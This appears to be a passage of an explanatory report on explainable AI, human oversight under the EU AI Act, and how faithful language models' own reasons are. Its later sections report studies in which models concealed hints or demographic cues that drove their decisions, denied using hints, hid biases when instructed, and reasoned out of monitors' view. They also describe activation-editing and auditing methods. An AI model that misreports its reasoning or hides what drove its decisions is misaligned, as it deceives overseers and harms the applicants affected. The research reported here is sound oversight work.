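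These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the test conditions were unusually favourable to explanations. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, so the explanation itself shows that the answer is wrong. The explanation "Your debt counted for −17.5 points" doesn't let a loan officer check in the same way whether an applicant will repay. It could still help the officer notice an out-of-date debt figure, which the officer can check against the file.

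Organizations can also force people to think first, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also led people to follow less of the good advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction may be a poor measure of how well explanations work.

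### Evidence from professionals

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians who used AI on medical images. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnosis improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it, while four found no significant change.

The results from doctors look much better than those from online workers, but many of the studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received the AI's help. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with help from an AI that included explanations. The AI's diagnosis could account for the whole improvement, even without the explanations.

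A stronger design deliberately gives clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one such study, in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But the review also found over-reliance in some studies where explanations were very reassuring. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* similarly warns that a persuasive heat map can hide a model's failure.

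There is much less evidence on judges and loan officers. Legal experts struggled with the credit explanations in the study by State and colleagues, but they weren't deciding whether to lend, so the study can't show whether explanations improve lending decisions.

### What the pooled results show

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers, and compared advice with and without explanations. To compare results across different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average performance by the standard deviation.

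In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 106 experiments to study the wider question of whether people and AI do better together. They returned to this question in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using a new set of papers about generative AI. A positive number in the table means the first group did better.

| Comparison | Source | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
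|---|---|---|
| People with AI and explanations, against people without help | Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with AI and explanations, against people with AI only | Haag | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The same, generative AI | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
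| The same, generative AI | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row shows the effect of adding explanations to the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54 percent of people who get only the advice, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect. The true effect may be smaller still. When Haag excluded the studies with a high risk of bias, the difference fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero. The difference was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but this variation between types could easily be due to chance.

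*AutoAnalysis* reports a more favorable result for explanations, with larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself. However, those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it is only indirectly relevant to tools such as credit scores. Haag's direct comparison is better evidence, and it suggests a small average benefit at most.

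### Time and expertise

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found that few researchers had taken users' expertise into account, and experiments on time were just as scarce. Researchers now know more about why time matters. Suppose the maze AI is wrong on one maze in five, and that checking always reveals the right exit. Checking raises a person's pay by an average of 10 cents a maze if a correct answer pays 50 cents, but by only 0.2 cents if it pays 1 cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in a hundred, checking adds only half a cent even when a correct answer pays 50 cents. Improving a system therefore gives people less reason to check it, although each remaining mistake may be just as harmful.

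Explanations can also save time without improving decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent of the beer group and 32 percent of the book group said the highlights helped them read faster. A person who reads only the highlighted words may miss the sentence that shows the AI is wrong. Haag's analysis measures accuracy but not decision time. There is still no good general estimate of how long a loan officer or doctor needs to check an explanation properly.

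The pooled results on expertise conflict. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participants, but in the newer experiments online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Averages can also hide large differences within a profession. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten sonographers who estimated the age of fetuses from scans varied in trust, reliance and performance. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites evidence that explanations can support less experienced staff, but can also lead to over-reliance if the system's limitations aren't clear.

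How good people are compared with the AI seems to matter more than their job. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for different tasks, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. People scored 55 percent on the reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

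### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people should be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles are among the postponed rules, so they don't yet apply to credit scoring.

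Under the Act, overseers should also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias named in the Act, although overseers probably have others. Being aware of a general tendency may not help much with a particular case. In the apartment experiment, the warning that worked identified the unusual apartments and why they were unusual. Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance. In the loan example, the officer lost eight correct decisions through under-reliance, as many as the officer gained by catching wrong advice.

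The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms. After surveying 41 policies, Green argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could review both before the agency goes ahead.

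In experiments, people given AI advice usually do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and explanations add little on average. A lender therefore can't assume that a loan officer will catch its model's mistakes just because the officer can see the model's reasons and override it.

One reply is that most experiments don't give people the advantages that real overseers have. Online workers usually judge a case from the same information as the AI, whereas a loan officer can phone the applicant and learn that a debt was paid last week. An overseer who sees many cases could also notice that a system has started refusing everybody and switch it off, but experiments on single decisions don't test this. These advantages are a good reason to keep people involved, but only if they have the time and authority to use what they learn.

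Defenders can also say that accuracy isn't the only purpose of oversight. An applicant may want a person to hear their side and take responsibility for the decision, even if the software would make slightly fewer mistakes. But this doesn't answer Green's worry about blame, since an officer with two minutes for each file could be held responsible for errors that nobody could reasonably have caught. The Act also requires documentation and testing of the system itself, which makes weak oversight less dangerous without making it effective.

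Organizations might get more from people by giving them a different job. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, though this finding is exploratory too. The lender could let its software score applications while officers verify the facts in the files, where they can find things the software can't.

A lender whose loan officers review the software's advice can test whether they catch its errors by adding applications with deliberately wrong advice to their queues and stopping the resulting decisions before they take effect. Counting how often officers overrule the software isn't enough, because a low count could mean either that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If officers caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, while catching 80 of 200 would narrow the range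 to about 33 to 47 percent. The lender should also check how often officers reject good advice during the test, because people who expect traps may start overruling everything.

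## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A recruiter or loan officer can get advice from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The organization writes instructions, called a prompt, adds an applicant's file and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The reasons are in ordinary prose, which is much easier to read than a table of Shapley values, but they may omit what determined the recommendation.

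### From fixed features to free text

Nearly all the whole-model methods in the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues assumed a table with a fixed list of features. The invented lender's model has three features, so an examiner can query all eight profiles. A résumé has no such list, and a language model might respond to a degree, a hobby, a spelling mistake or the tone of a cover letter. Unlike in the data broker example, the examiner can see the input, down to every word of the résumé, but doesn't know which differences matter.

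The prompt is also part of the black box. Two employers who give the same model different instructions are running different decision systems, so auditors may learn little about one by auditing the other.

The survey's four problems all apply to language models. Outcome explanation is the easiest to adapt, because an examiner can edit a résumé and run the model again. For inspection, the examiner can add one detail to every résumé and average the change in the acceptance rate, which gives the same information as a partial dependence plot. Model explanation is harder because a surrogate needs features. Somebody has to code each résumé into a table first, and the surrogate will miss the influence of anything they didn't code. Transparent box design is an alternative to letting the language model decide. The lender could use the model only to extract income and debt from an applicant's letter,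 and then decide by a printed rule. The extraction could go wrong, but the applicant could check both figures.

In the survey's definitions, someone derives an explanation from the black box's behavior, for example by fitting a local rule, and can then measure how well the rule matches the model. The definitions don't cover explanations that the black box writes itself. A language model generates both its decision and its reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons describe what caused the decision.

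### Plausible reasons and the one-detail test

A reason is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, show that a reason can be plausible without being faithful. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness. Neither answer cited religion, so a loan officer who saw only one of them would have had no reason to object.

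The basic test is to change one detail, see whether the decision changes, and see whether the stated reasons mention the detail. One changed decision isn't enough to show a general tendency, so Arcuschin and colleagues count pairs. If N applications each have a version with the detail and a version without it, then

effect = (pairs where only the version with the detail succeeds − pairs where only the other version succeeds) / N

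A detail counts as an unverbalized bias if its effect on the decisions is too large to be chance and the model's stated reasons cite it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs with different decisions. "Bias" here means only a systematic effect, so some of these details might be legitimate grounds for a decision.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows why both directions matter. The study gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, 24,024 pairs of job candidates who were identical except for their names. The model gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favoring the distinctively White name in 953 and the distinctively Black name in 443, a gap of 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If race made no difference, we would expect about 698 each way, give or take 19, so chance can't explain the gap. But a single pair could easily have suggested the opposite bias, as 443 did. Some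 of the differences may also have come from the particular names rather than race. Comparing two names from the same group would show how often that happens.

Testing pairs takes much less data than comparing real groups. If the model's decisions differed in the same share of pairs, about 1,000 pairs would detect a gap of 2.1 points 80 percent of the time. Detecting the same gap between two separate groups would take about 8,700 people in each, if the model accepted roughly half of them. However, paired tests can detect only discriminatory treatment, not discriminatory effects.

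### Do models disclose the hints they use?

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether these steps faithfully describe how a model reaches its answer. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they put misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written steps didn't mention them.

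A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

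Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used hardly predicted its rate.

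Young also tried a second way of judging, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models. It gave quite different results for the five hints that added text.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
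| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any passage that stated the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter standard and judged whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless we know how the researchers defined disclosure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

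People who receive a decision may never see the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, which may simply have made many of the final answers short. Either way, an applicant who gets only the final text would miss most of the disclosures.

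*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a reasonable objection to all these tests, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence, and one that omits a hint may still describe the other steps correctly. Such an explanation may be good enough for someone studying how a model does arithmetic, but not for a loan applicant whose religion changed the decision, because the omitted factor is the one they would want to challenge.

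*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that, without being given hints, gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely.

The latest models may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Buyers can't easily compare models on this point. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests,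 and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently.

### Hiring decisions

Unlike planted answer keys, which are unusual, clues about the writer appear in every résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

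With simple prompts, this almost eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. For the model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. They suspected that the diversity language in one company's description was causing the gaps, but the gaps remained when they removed it.

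Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning of three commercial models that showed significant gaps. Karvonen and Marks also found no mention in the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, on the 63 résumés where changing the apparent race or gender had changed its decision. With 63 cases, the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as about 5 percent, but a recruiter who relied on the reasons would nearly always have missed the bias.

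Arcuschin and colleagues largely confirmed this in 2026. They tested seven models and used another language model to suggest which details to vary, but their résumés came from the same dataset, so the replication isn't fully independent. In five models, gender affected decisions without appearing in the stated reasons, and in five, race did. These effects were mostly 3 to 5 points and again favored women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. The search also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favored candidates who spoke Spanish, and two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in a formal tone. When the researchers instructed a model to hide a bias, their method detected it in 34 of 40 cases, so a model may be biased even if the method finds nothing.

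Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, so a model could pass the test by naming an applicant's ethnicity and denying that it matters, even if the ethnicity influenced its decision.

The direction of bias also varies between studies. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favored White and male names. Models from 2024 and later either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and female names, by up to 5.8. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study supports the finding about decisions but can't test the reasons models give. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic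 groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, removed names but left details such as languages and hobbies. All 18 models tested could still identify candidates' demographics, and they favored details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

Results also depend on what a model is asked to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. A model that invites more women to interviews could therefore still recommend paying them less. The written recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, but this largely reflected adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés. An auditor who compared the tone of reasons without matching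 the résumés could mistake this difference for the model's own bias.

Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. In one setting tested by Karvonen and Marks, the measurable racial gap disappeared when the model reasoned first, but returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. An employer that audits its software with explanations switched on but runs it with them off hasn't audited the system it uses. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 count selections, so they could catch gaps that don't show in the model's reasons, but only if they test the prompt the employer actually uses.

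### Reading and editing a model's internals

While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks used these to reduce the bias. From a separate set of artificial examples, they calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that roughly corresponds to race or gender. If v is the activation for part of a résumé and b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edited activation is

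v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves a résumé from 2.8 to 2 and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit throughout four open models. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the smallest model lost the most.

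The edit is also evidence about what caused the decisions. If removing the information about gender closes the gap, the model was probably using that information. A classifier that detects gender in the activations can't show this. The test isn't conclusive, because the direction might include other things that go with race or gender in the examples, but it is much better evidence than the model's own account. An examiner needs access to the model's internals to run the test, and a lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't provide that access.

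The examiner also has to know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more open-ended method. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation h into a text z, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

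where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A text that captures more of the original makes the rebuilding easier. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations, and their texts could reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation.

An examiner could translate a hiring model's activations into text just after the model reads a résumé. If the texts repeatedly mentioned the candidate's sex, the examiner would have a good reason to change the sex and run the résumé again. The text alone wouldn't prove that sex affected the decision. It might not even be true, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activations, and the statements are never directly checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts sometimes contain made-up details, though the general theme is usually right.

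Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with these texts and less than 3 percent without them. The method takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it translates. Anthropic tries to corroborate what the texts suggest with other methods before fully trusting it. Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. For now, the texts are better suited to helping an examiner choose what to test than to settling a dispute about a decision.

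### What written reasons are good for

A language model's explanations of its decisions carry information about how it behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted a model's answers to related questions more accurately when they were given its explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's behavior, though the size of the benefit depends on which questions the researchers ask.

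These results are compatible with the hiring studies, because written reasons can help readers understand a model's usual behavior without revealing an occasional bias. Suppose debt decides 96 of every 100 loan applications and religion decides the other four. An explanation that always cites debt would help a reader predict most decisions but would never reveal the discrimination.

A language model's reasons also contain claims that people can check. If a model rejects a candidate for having "no experience managing staff" but the résumé lists five years of it, the recruiter can correct the mistake without knowing anything about activations. A Shapley value of −17.5 for the whole work history wouldn't expose that error. If the employer passed on the reason, the candidate could also correct it, so even a wrong reason is useful for contesting a decision.

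A reason can also be tested against the model's behavior. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) gives the example of a hiring recommendation, where a tester asks the model to rewrite the résumé so that its recommendation would change, then submits the new version to see whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at producing edits that changed their decisions. When the prompt guided models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision. A developer who judges explanations by how sensible they look could therefore choose the less faithful ones.

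Asking a model about its decision is less dependable than testing it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that they had used to answer. If a recruiter asks whether a candidate's sex affected a recommendation and the model says no, that answer is only more generated text. It would be better to change the name and pronouns and run the résumé again, preferably repeating the test across a few hundred résumés.
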